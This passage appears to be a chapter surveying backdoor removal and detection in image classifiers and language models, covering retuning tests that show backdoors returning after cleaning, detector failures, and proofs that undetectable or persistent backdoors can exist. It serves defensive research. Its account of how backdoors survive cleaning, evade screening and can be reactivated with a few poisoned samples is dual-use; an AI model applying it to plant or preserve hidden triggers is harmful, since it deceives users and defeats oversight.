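Two of the programme's methods address the weak signal from clean data by changing the weights. SEAM, or selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean images with random labels so that it forgets both the backdoor and its real task, then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled images. ETF-FT overwrites the final layer with fixed, evenly spaced weights and fine-tunes the rest of the network to fit them. In both cases the model suddenly fits its training data badly, which should produce much larger gradients than fine-tuning a model that already fits well. Neither method provides a gradient for a unit that stays off on every clean image, unless changes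 elsewhere switch it on. The chapter says that SEAM outperformed earlier defences and that ETF-FT worked on many architectures, but gives no scores for either.

For language models, SRI built Tele-LoRA, which generates a corrective adapter from the suspect model's activations on harmless sentences. It is trained on models with known backdoors. Because it needs no gradients from the suspect model, it uses much less memory than fine-tuning. But the experiments Reese and colleagues describe tested it on jailbreaks, so they don't show how well it removes backdoors.

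None of the methods in the chapter uses sharpness-aware minimisation, so TrojAI doesn't independently test FT-SAM. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. Mitigation reduced the threat in their programme, but they warn that a defender can't be certain the treated model is clean.

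## Testing whether a backdoor is gone

FT-SAM lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 95.71% to 2.47%, but ASR is the share of triggered images on which the attacker's class wins, so it doesn't measure how narrowly that class loses on the rest. In the earlier example, a neuron added 10 points to the attacker's class on triggered images and overturned the correct class's 5-point lead. Suppose fine-tuning cuts this contribution to 4 points. The correct class then leads by 1 point on every triggered image, so the ASR is zero. But the neuron still responds to the trigger, and raising its contribution by slightly more than 1 point would bring the backdoor back, whereas a clean network would first have to develop such a neuron.

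*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looked for remnants of backdoors in cleaned models by teaching the models their old backdoors again. If a cleaned model learns its old backdoor much faster than a model that never had one, part of the backdoor has probably survived.

### The retuning test

The test has four steps:

1. Clean the backdoored model and measure its ASR.
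2. Assemble a small retuning set. On CIFAR-10, it contains 1,000 training images, of which between one and ten carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The others are clean and keep accuracy from falling.
3. Fine-tune the cleaned model on this set for five epochs and measure the ASR again.
4. Do the same to a clean model as a control.

The number of triggered images in the retuning set depends on the attack. Min and colleagues used one for Blended, two for LC (an attack that leaves labels correct), five for BadNets and ten for SSBA, whereas the attacker had originally poisoned 2,500. The set has to contain very few triggered images because the clean model would otherwise learn the backdoor too. Ten BadNets images were enough to raise the clean model's ASR significantly.

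The table gives results for ResNet-18 classifiers with 5% of the training data poisoned. Feature shift tuning (FST), an earlier method from largely the same team, fine-tunes on clean data while pushing the final layer away from its original weights, which forces the features to change too. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger, then fine-tunes on images that carry it and have correct labels. True-trigger cleaning fine-tunes in the same way, but with the real trigger.

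| Model | Average ASR before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model (control) | 0.72% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% | 2.73% |
| True-trigger cleaning | 1.34% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% | 2.22% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.48% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% | 83.90% |
| FT-SAM | 3.02% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% | 87.26% |
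| BTI-DBF | 1.55% | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% | 92.09% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.66% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% | 93.94% |
| i-BAU | 2.88% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% | 98.32% |

FST had the lowest average ASR of any method before retuning, but retuning brought backdoors back more strongly in models treated with FST than in those treated with FT-SAM or pruning. ASR before retuning would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a defense on its own.

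Min and colleagues repeated the test with other networks, datasets and poisoning rates. Across their main settings, the ASR returned to an average of about 82% after adversarial neuron pruning, 85% after FST and 76% after FT-SAM. The FT-SAM results varied widely. With 5% poisoning, they averaged about 57% on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, 91% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on Tiny ImageNet. In DenseNet-161, the ASR of the LC backdoor returned to only 12.23%, compared with 4.44% for the clean control.

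FT-SAM might have done better with its developers' settings. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs with ρ set to 1, whereas the developers used 100 epochs and a ρ of 2. Training longer with a larger ρ could move the weights further from the backdoor. But the milder settings had already lowered the average ASR to 3.02%, so a defender relying on the usual measurements would have had no reason to continue.

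Backdoors don't always return after retuning. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data, retuning a pruned model raised the Blended backdoor's attack success rate only from 0.29% to 0.82%. Pruning may have removed the backdoor completely, or one triggered image may have been too weak a test.

### What true-trigger cleaning shows

For true-trigger cleaning, Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of the fine-tuning images, kept the correct labels and trained for 20 epochs. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. After this cleaning, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%, slightly below the clean model's 2.73%. Thorough removal therefore seems possible without training a new network.

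An ordinary defender can't do this, because it requires the trigger. Removal may also be only part of the reason for the low score. True-trigger cleaning teaches the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present, and a model that has learned this could resist retuning even if traces of the backdoor remain.

### Measuring ASR between two sets of weights

The second diagnostic asks how close the cleaned model still is to the backdoored one. Min and colleagues drew a straight line between the two models in weight space:

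W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

W₀ holds the backdoored model's weights and W₁ the cleaned model's. The researchers interpolated linearly between them, from W₀ at t = 0 to W₁ at t = 1, so a weight that is 2 in W₀ and 1 in W₁ is 1.5 at t = 0.5. They built the network at many values of t and measured the attack success rate (ASR) of each one.

For the ordinary removal methods, the ASR had risen above 20% at points less than halfway from the backdoored model to the cleaned one. After true-trigger cleaning, it was at most 2% in that region and stayed low until t fell below about 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored model.

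One simple explanation for these curves is that the backdoor works at any point on the line within a fixed distance of W₀. Suppose that distance is 1. If cleaning moves the weights a distance of 2, the backdoor reappears at t = 0.5. If cleaning moves them a distance of 5, it reappears at t = 0.2. Both cleaned models have a low ASR, but the first is only 1 unit from the edge of the backdoored region and the second is 4 units from it, so retuning can restore the backdoor in the first with a much smaller change to the weights.

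The researchers also interpolated linearly between the weights of the model cleaned with the true trigger and those of the other cleaned models. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low along each path. The cleaned models therefore seem to share one low-ASR region of weight space, and the ordinary methods stop near its edge.

Clean accuracy hardly changed along the line from the backdoored model to the cleaned ones. Clean data again provides a weak signal, so a defender can't use clean images to draw a useful version of the curve.

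The curves are consistent with the retuning results, but they don't prove that distance along this line controls how fast a backdoor returns. Retuning can follow a different path through weight space, and cleaning with the true trigger may change the model in other ways that matter more.

### Path-aware minimisation

Min and colleagues developed path-aware minimisation (PAM) to move the cleaned weights further from the backdoored ones. It starts at W₀ and repeats two steps. The first finds a point between the current weights W and the backdoored weights:

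W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.

The second computes the gradient at that point but applies it to the current weights:

W ← W − η∇L(W̃).

SAM also computes its gradient at a nearby point, but it moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. PAM always moves back towards the backdoored model. In the example above, ordinary fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels would slow down soon after the weights had moved a distance of 1, because the model would then answer correctly. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient half a unit closer to W₀, where the backdoor still works and the loss is high. It therefore continues to take large steps until the weights are about 1.5 units away. (At the very first step W equals W₀, so the formula divides zero by zero, as FT-SAM's does on a new LoRA adapter.)

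The loss L has to include triggered images, because clean images show almost no difference along the path. PAM uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed trigger to make substitutes for the triggered images and combines them with clean data.

On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, PAM left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On the other two networks and at 10% poisoning, the average ASR after retuning was between 3.73% and 4.97%. This average was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, where the SSBA backdoor's ASR rose back to 14.26%.

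The reconstructed trigger alone doesn't explain this success, since BTI-DBF used the same trigger and the ASR of its backdoors returned to 92.09%. Combining that trigger with SAM didn't help either. A Blended backdoor still had an ASR of 42.49% before retuning, and the average ASR over the four attacks was 96.53% afterwards. The direction PAM uses to find its gradient therefore seems to matter.

A larger ρ gives more protection but slightly lowers accuracy. After retuning, a Blended backdoor's attack success rate was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1, 2.69% with ρ = 0.5 and 0.30% with ρ = 0.9. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.03% to 91.99% as ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. For their main CIFAR-10 results, the researchers set ρ to 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, although a defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. The researchers recommend choosing ρ so that clean accuracy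 stays above a fixed level, such as 92%.

### Does it matter if a backdoor can return?

Retuning requires access to the weights, and someone who can retrain a deployed model could plant a new backdoor in it anyway. The test might therefore reveal remnants that no outside attacker could use. But Min and colleagues report that they could also reactivate backdoors in cleaned models using only queries.

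Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, so an attacker might also get them to do the retuning by slipping a few triggered images into that data. Five such images among 1,000 were enough to restore a BadNets backdoor that FT-SAM had apparently removed. A clean model would learn little from so few examples, which means the attack takes far less poisoned data when part of the backdoor remains.

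### Later tests on image classifiers

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are unconnected with FT-SAM's developers, ran the retuning test on more attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and nine on German traffic signs, but didn't include FT-SAM. The table gives the average ASR before and after retuning.

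| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-trigger cleaning | 0.44% → 10.04% | 0.00% → 4.24% | 0.00% → 0.40% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 12.86% → 45.18% | 14.82% → 64.61% | 0.00% → 31.89% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17.07% → 51.35% | 34.73% → 82.03% | 10.64% → 63.54% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49% → 68.33% | 2.44% → 75.95% | 13.85% → 35.54% |

Most of the methods again left backdoors that retuning could restore, so the main finding held up. PAM did much worse than its developers had reported. Zhu and colleagues blame its dependence on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when their features overlap with those of ordinary images. The Refool attack, for example, uses a trigger that looks like a reflection on glass. After PAM, retuning brought Refool's attack success rate back to 82.50% on CIFAR-10.

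Poor reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because Refool's ASR also returned to 70.80% after cleaning with the true trigger. That one attack accounts for most of the 10.04% average in the table. The same team's method, BI-BAU, alters clean images so that they activate the backdoor but remain recognisable, then trains the model to label them correctly. It kept Refool's ASR at 11.60%. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.91% to 12.48% after retuning, and clean accuracy was about six points lower than before cleaning. The team also chose different settings for Refool and several other difficult attacks, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

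Some results from the two studies contradict each other. Both teams tested BadNets in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and five triggered retuning images. In the first study, the ASR after retuning was 100% for the model cleaned with adversarial neuron pruning and 1.47% for the model cleaned with PAM. In the second, it was 3.60% with pruning and 58.10% with PAM. The cleaning settings and retuning sets may have differed. Zhu and colleagues state that they added clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be 10 images. This could be a slip for the 2% in the original test. If 0.02% is correct, a third of the retuning images carried the trigger, which made the test much harsher. They write that clean models resisted the retuning but give no figures.

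They also measured remnants without retraining, using the Backdoor Existence Coefficient, introduced by other researchers in 2024. To compute it, they found the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations in the cleaned model with those in the backdoored model and a clean one. A score of 1 means the cleaned model is maximally similar to the backdoored model, and 0 means it is no more similar than the clean model is. Zhu and colleagues published rescaled scores. On the original scale, BadNets scored about 0.62 after pruning and 0.11 after shared adversarial unlearning.

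Judging by these scores, pruning left much more of the backdoor behind than shared adversarial unlearning did. Retuning pointed the other way, with an ASR of 3.60% after pruning and 96.90% after shared adversarial unlearning. The two measurements may come from separate runs, but a gap this large suggests that similar activations and easy relearning are different properties. A defender shouldn't treat a good result on one test as a substitute for running the other.

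### Language models and the choice of control

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied the test to LoRA adapters for small language models. They cleaned the adapters with several methods that edit weights directly, then fine-tuned them on five triggered examples. After one epoch, the clean base model's ASR was still 0%, but for most of the cleaning methods the ASR had returned to 91.7–100%. These methods included adversarial neuron pruning and the edit that Kim and colleagues use to delete a backdoor's direction.

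After a second epoch, the clean base model had also reached 100%, so measuring only then would have shown no difference between a badly cleaned adapter and a model that never had a backdoor. The test has to stop before the clean model learns the trigger.

The choice of control also matters. A harmless adapter, trained on an ordinary task, reached an ASR of only 41.7% after two epochs. Even the clean base model, which had never had the backdoor, learned it quickly by comparison. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the harmless adapter's update, preserving its size and all its singular values, the ASR after two epochs rose to 100%. The adapter's resistance therefore came from the direction of its update. Some of these percentages are based on only 12 prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

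*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, a 2026 paper, reports similar results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The paper introduces OrthoPurify, which removes a backdoor's directions from the weights, and tests it by retraining cleaned models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. Models cleaned by fine-pruning or by Zheng and colleagues' channel pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while OrthoPurify slowed the return considerably. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so some of the return may be ordinary learning from the new samples.

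### Without the trigger

All these tests require the trigger, which a defender usually lacks. The retuning test also requires a comparable clean model, and a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

One substitute is a reconstructed trigger. The defender can check that the pattern works on the suspect model before cleaning, then retune the cleaned model with it. If the cleaned model relearns the pattern much faster than a suitable control does, the cleaning was probably incomplete. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the backdoor may be gone or the pattern may have captured only part of the real trigger.

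A defender who plants a practice backdoor in a copy of the suspect model to choose ρ, as suggested earlier, can also retune the cleaned copy on a few examples of the planted trigger. The original suspect model can serve as the control because it was never trained on that trigger. If the planted backdoor returns quickly, the defender has good reason to distrust the cleaning. If it doesn't, the method works on that kind of backdoor, but the unknown one may behave differently. In the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10, even cleaning with the true trigger didn't last on Refool, though it did on BadNets.

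## Attackers who know the defence, and proofs of undetectability

Apart from the hardened, flat backdoors, few of the attacks so far were designed to beat the defence they faced. An adaptive attacker knows how the defender will screen or clean the model and builds the backdoor to withstand it. A defender whose detector fails can still hope to find a better one, but cryptographers have proved that no efficient detector can exist for certain backdoors, under some widely trusted assumptions.

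### Existing attacks against pruning and fine-tuning

Many attackers try to hide the trigger from people looking at the images, or to make the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary ones. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested whether such backdoors also withstand defences that change the weights. The researchers planted twelve kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, then tried four pruning and five fine-tuning defences.

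FT-SAM did best of the nine defences and was the only one to bring every backdoor below an ASR of 25%. Ten of the twelve backdoors ended below 6%, while the two most resistant, Adap-Blend and Narcissus, still worked on 22.40% and 23.98% of triggered images. The average ASR was 5.4% after FT-SAM and 42.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. FT-SAM's developers had no part in this comparison, so it independently supports their results. The paper counts any ASR below 60% as a failed attack, which is generous to the defender.

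The other defences all failed badly against some attacks. For example, feature shift tuning left the Blended backdoor with a 100% success rate, and i-BAU left the same rate for DFBA, an attack that edits a few weights directly.

The researchers also tested why existing attacks are vulnerable. They used the real triggers to find the neurons that responded most, then set those neurons' weights to zero. For each of ten attacks, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. This is more direct evidence that a few neurons carry most ordinary backdoors than the correlations Zhu and colleagues found.

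FT-SAM was less reliable on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a newer architecture, InceptionNeXt. Three of the eight attacks survived it, with ASRs of 98.90% for AdvDoor, 83.37% for Narcissus and 76.00% for SSDT. i-BAU and channel pruning also left AdvDoor at 60% or higher. On German traffic signs, the best of these three defences left Narcissus with an ASR of 54.55%. The paper also introduces an attack designed to be stealthy in the weights, which kept an ASR of at least 80% on CIFAR-10 after each of the nine defences.

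The nine defences all try to remove a backdoor, so these results don't directly measure weight screening. Tests of weight screening against adaptive attackers are hard to find. Neither DFBScanner nor the singular-value detector for adapters is claimed to protect against them. Huster and colleagues tested their linear classifier on networks that included evasive backdoors, but those backdoors predate the classifier by two years, so they couldn't have been designed to evade it.

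A defender can keep the fitted detector and its reference models private to make it harder for attackers to test their models against the detector, but an attacker could train a similar detector and use that instead.

### Detectors that fail without an adaptive attacker

Some detectors fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-tested three well-known detectors, mostly on the simple backdoors they were designed to find. All three run the model rather than screen its weights, but they share some weaknesses with weight screening.

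Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest pattern that sends images to each class, and flags the model if one pattern is unusually small. It calculates

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

and treats anything above 2 as a backdoor. Suppose a model has two classes, with patterns of size 20 and 100. The median is 60 and both sizes are 40 away from it, so the index is 40/(1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same answer. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, much as the row-average test gives every two-class model a Q of 1.

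Neural Cleanse also worked poorly on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse told the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and passed both in five.

ABS looks for a single neuron, or a small group, that can push the model towards one class. It missed backdoors planted by poisoning 11% of the training data, although the triggers worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning, such as 50%, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it out. If so, ABS works best on attacks that few people would use, because attackers would want to poison as little data as possible. ABS also missed backdoors planted with only small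 changes to the weights. On CIFAR-10, it gave a ResNet-18 with such a backdoor a score of 0.218 and a clean one 0.212.

The third detector, MNTD, is the most similar to weight screening because it also learns from thousands of reference models, though it uses their outputs on a few chosen inputs instead of their weights. Its developers had reported good ROC-AUCs, but a defender needs a threshold to classify a single suspect model. When Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the reference models, accuracy on new models was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing.

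MNTD was also sensitive to how long the suspect models had trained. On VGG11 networks that had all trained for 50 epochs, its ROC-AUC was 0.43. When the clean networks trained for 100 epochs instead, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.13, so MNTD usually ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Lelle's norms similarly depended on training settings. A defender who gets a reassuring score should therefore check whether anyone has tested the detector on models with the same design and similar training.

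### What undetectable means

Developers could fix many of these faults, and attackers could then adapt. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker could gain a permanent advantage. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it change the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The key serves as the trigger, although the alteration may differ between inputs.

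An honest company would run an agreed training procedure, while a dishonest one runs a different procedure that also produces the key. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector A satisfies

|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model]| ≤ a negligible amount.

The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which differed by about 0.96 for DFBScanner. If a backdoor were undetectable, any detector that caught 97% of the backdoored models would also flag about 97% of the clean ones, and its ROC-AUC would be almost exactly 0.5.

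"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined here in terms of a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An amount is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n².

The definition comes in two main strengths, black-box and white-box. In the black-box version, the detector can only choose inputs and observe the model's outputs. In the white-box version, it receives the complete model, including every weight, and still can't do better than guess. Only the white-box version rules out weight screening. Reference models don't help there, because the definition already allows the detector to run both training procedures and produce its own.

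### The theorems and their assumptions

The black-box theorem covers any training procedure. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor such that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

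This holds even if the defender can read the weights. That is a problem for trigger inversion, which uses gradients calculated from the weights to search for such an input. Weight screening may still work, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who examines the network's structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such a person might find it. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help outsiders make new ones.

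The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that builds a network with a single hidden layer of cosine units, sets that layer's weights at random, and trains only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between any two grid points. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

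A dishonest trainer can then plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, even one with access to the full network and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor works on every input only if the trained output layer also keeps ordinary inputs from lying extremely close to the decision boundary.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of randomly weighted ReLU units. The result depends on sparse principal component analysis being computationally hard. This is the problem of finding a hidden direction that has few nonzero entries and along which random data varies more than in other directions. However, anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out how to trigger a random-feature backdoor on other inputs.

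The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can if honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem allows any training method before obfuscation. It assumes one-way functions and a strong kind of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this kind, no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

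| Theorem | Models covered | What the detector may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any model | Outputs on chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden cosine layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | One hidden ReLU layer with random, untrained weights | All weights and the training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
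| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks obfuscated after training | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their approach to language models, where an attacker can't make the tiny numerical changes that are possible in a loan application. To do this, they must also assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still looks ordinary.

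### Does persistence defeat sharpness-aware fine-tuning?

A client who can't detect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the returned model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a loss ℓ if the gradient is exactly zero at its weights:

∇ℓ(w) = 0.

Every neural network provably has a persistent counterpart that computes the same function. The counterpart is one layer deeper and larger by at most a constant factor. Its gradient is zero for every loss that depends only on the network's outputs, so no number of ordinary training steps changes it. The proof uses threshold units, which output either 0 or 1, so a small change to a weight often has no effect on the output.

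The theorem doesn't mention sharpness-aware minimisation, but FT-SAM would also leave the network unchanged. Because the gradient is zero, the formula for ε divides zero by zero, as it does at the first step on a new LoRA adapter. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes ε zero, so SAM and FT-SAM compute the gradient at the original weights, where it is still zero.

The true sharpness of such a network could still be high. The proof guarantees that the output stays the same when one weight changes, but a perturbation within SAM's radius can change many weights at once. A search that didn't rely on gradients might find a harmful combination of changes that SAM would miss.

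A fully persistent network would be easy to recognise, though, because its gradient stays at zero whatever the labels are. If a client gives an ordinary network deliberately wrong labels, the loss rises and the gradient normally becomes large, so a network whose gradient stays at zero can't have come from ordinary training. Being detectable in this way is consistent with the persistence theorem, which doesn't guarantee white-box undetectability.

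A more worrying possibility is that only the backdoor's own weights have zero gradients. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this happens in most natural versions of their black-box backdoor. Like the inactive ReLU unit described earlier, the part of the network that recognises the key stays off for ordinary inputs, while the rest of the network trains normally. If every weight leading to this part also has a zero gradient, FT-SAM can't switch it on by perturbing earlier layers, so the argument does extend to FT-SAM in this case.

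Zero gradients don't protect a backdoor from every defence, because weight decay and pruning can change weights whose gradient is zero. DFBA may be the closest practical example of such a backdoor, since it uses a single neuron in each layer except the last. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that fine-pruning lowered DFBA's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.03%, but even ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 10.10%, and FT-SAM to 5.24%. A backdoor that occupies only a few neurons can therefore be fragile, although the paper doesn't report whether DFBA's weights had zero gradients to begin with.

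Goldwasser and colleagues didn't establish whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also be made persistent, so their theorems don't show that a single backdoor can both evade every weight-screening method and survive gradient-based fine-tuning.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that poisoning training data will produce one. If any efficient detector clearly beats guessing on the backdoors a procedure makes, they are not undetectable in this sense. Linear weight classification did so on TrojAI's round 11 image classifiers, so the theorems can't apply to the way the organisers made those models. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing spectral methods can expose it.

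A detector's failure also does not show that a backdoor is undetectable. In TrojAI's round 13, the same linear method did little better than guessing, but Purdue's trigger inversion usually distinguished the backdoored models from the clean ones.

The random-feature theorems also exclude nearly every network in use today. They require the hidden weights to stay at their random starting values, but training changes the hidden weights of the classifiers and language models in earlier sections. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and it does not show that a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive the rest of training.

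Kalavasis and colleagues remove the restriction on training but add the obfuscation step. Their backdoored model looks like an obfuscated model without a backdoor, rather than like ordinary weights. A defender can therefore avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models, provided honest suppliers are willing to release ordinary weights. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical and leave it to later work to determine whether simpler obfuscation would be enough.

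The proofs describe what happens as n grows, and the number of input values has to grow with it. To know whether a defender could find a backdoor in one specific network, someone would have to estimate how hard the underlying mathematical problem is at that size.

The black-box theorem is closer to practice because it covers any model, and Goldwasser and colleagues think its construction is simple enough that it could be a workable attack. A defender who can only query a model through an online service cannot rule out this kind of backdoor with any amount of testing, which is reason enough to want access to the weights.

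A client who commissions a model can also supervise its training. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof must cover the random numbers too, or it would miss the random-feature backdoors. The client could supply these numbers or have several independent servers generate them. The trainer has to do considerably more work, and the client has to know which procedure to ask for. These methods don't help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

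### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. Its methods treat every model the same way and, under certain conditions, provably neutralise any backdoor in the model.

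The idea comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, such as 45, and asks the program for 20 + 45, which is 65, and 30 − 45, which is 85 modulo 100. The user then asks for 65 + 85, which gives 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

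An attacker who corrupted only a program's answer to 20 + 30 would achieve nothing, because the defender never asks the program for that sum. The same reasoning can protect a machine-learning model. The defender queries the model at random points, each of which looks like an ordinary input on its own, and combines the answers. To interfere, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, and a normal accuracy test would reveal those errors.

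For this to work, the correct answers must follow a pattern that links one input to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for these cases:

- **Global removal** produces a whole clean model. The true labels must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few strong components determine. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.
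- **Local removal** cleans the answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. The true labels must be close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs.

These conditions concern the task, not the suspect model, so the attacker can't violate them by building a cleverer backdoor. The defender also doesn't need to see the weights. The suspect model must be accurate on average, but the defender can check this with test data.

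The cleaned model is guaranteed to be essentially the same as one produced independently of the suspect model. For local removal, this means the two models' predictions differ by no more than a small fixed amount. Individual predictions can still be wrong, as in any honestly trained model, but the attacker no longer controls which ones.

The random queries must be spread over the whole range of ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing is a simpler defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it can stop an alteration from changing a prediction if the alteration is much smaller than the added noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger alteration. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging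 over nearby points returns the attacker's answer. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

Photographs and text aren't known to satisfy the conditions for provable removal. No formula gives the label of one traffic sign from the labels of randomly chosen signs, the way one sum can be calculated from others in the arithmetic example. The 2024 paper also proves that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the data. It presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might eventually work on real models. FT-SAM also treats a model without first detecting a backdoor, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for it.
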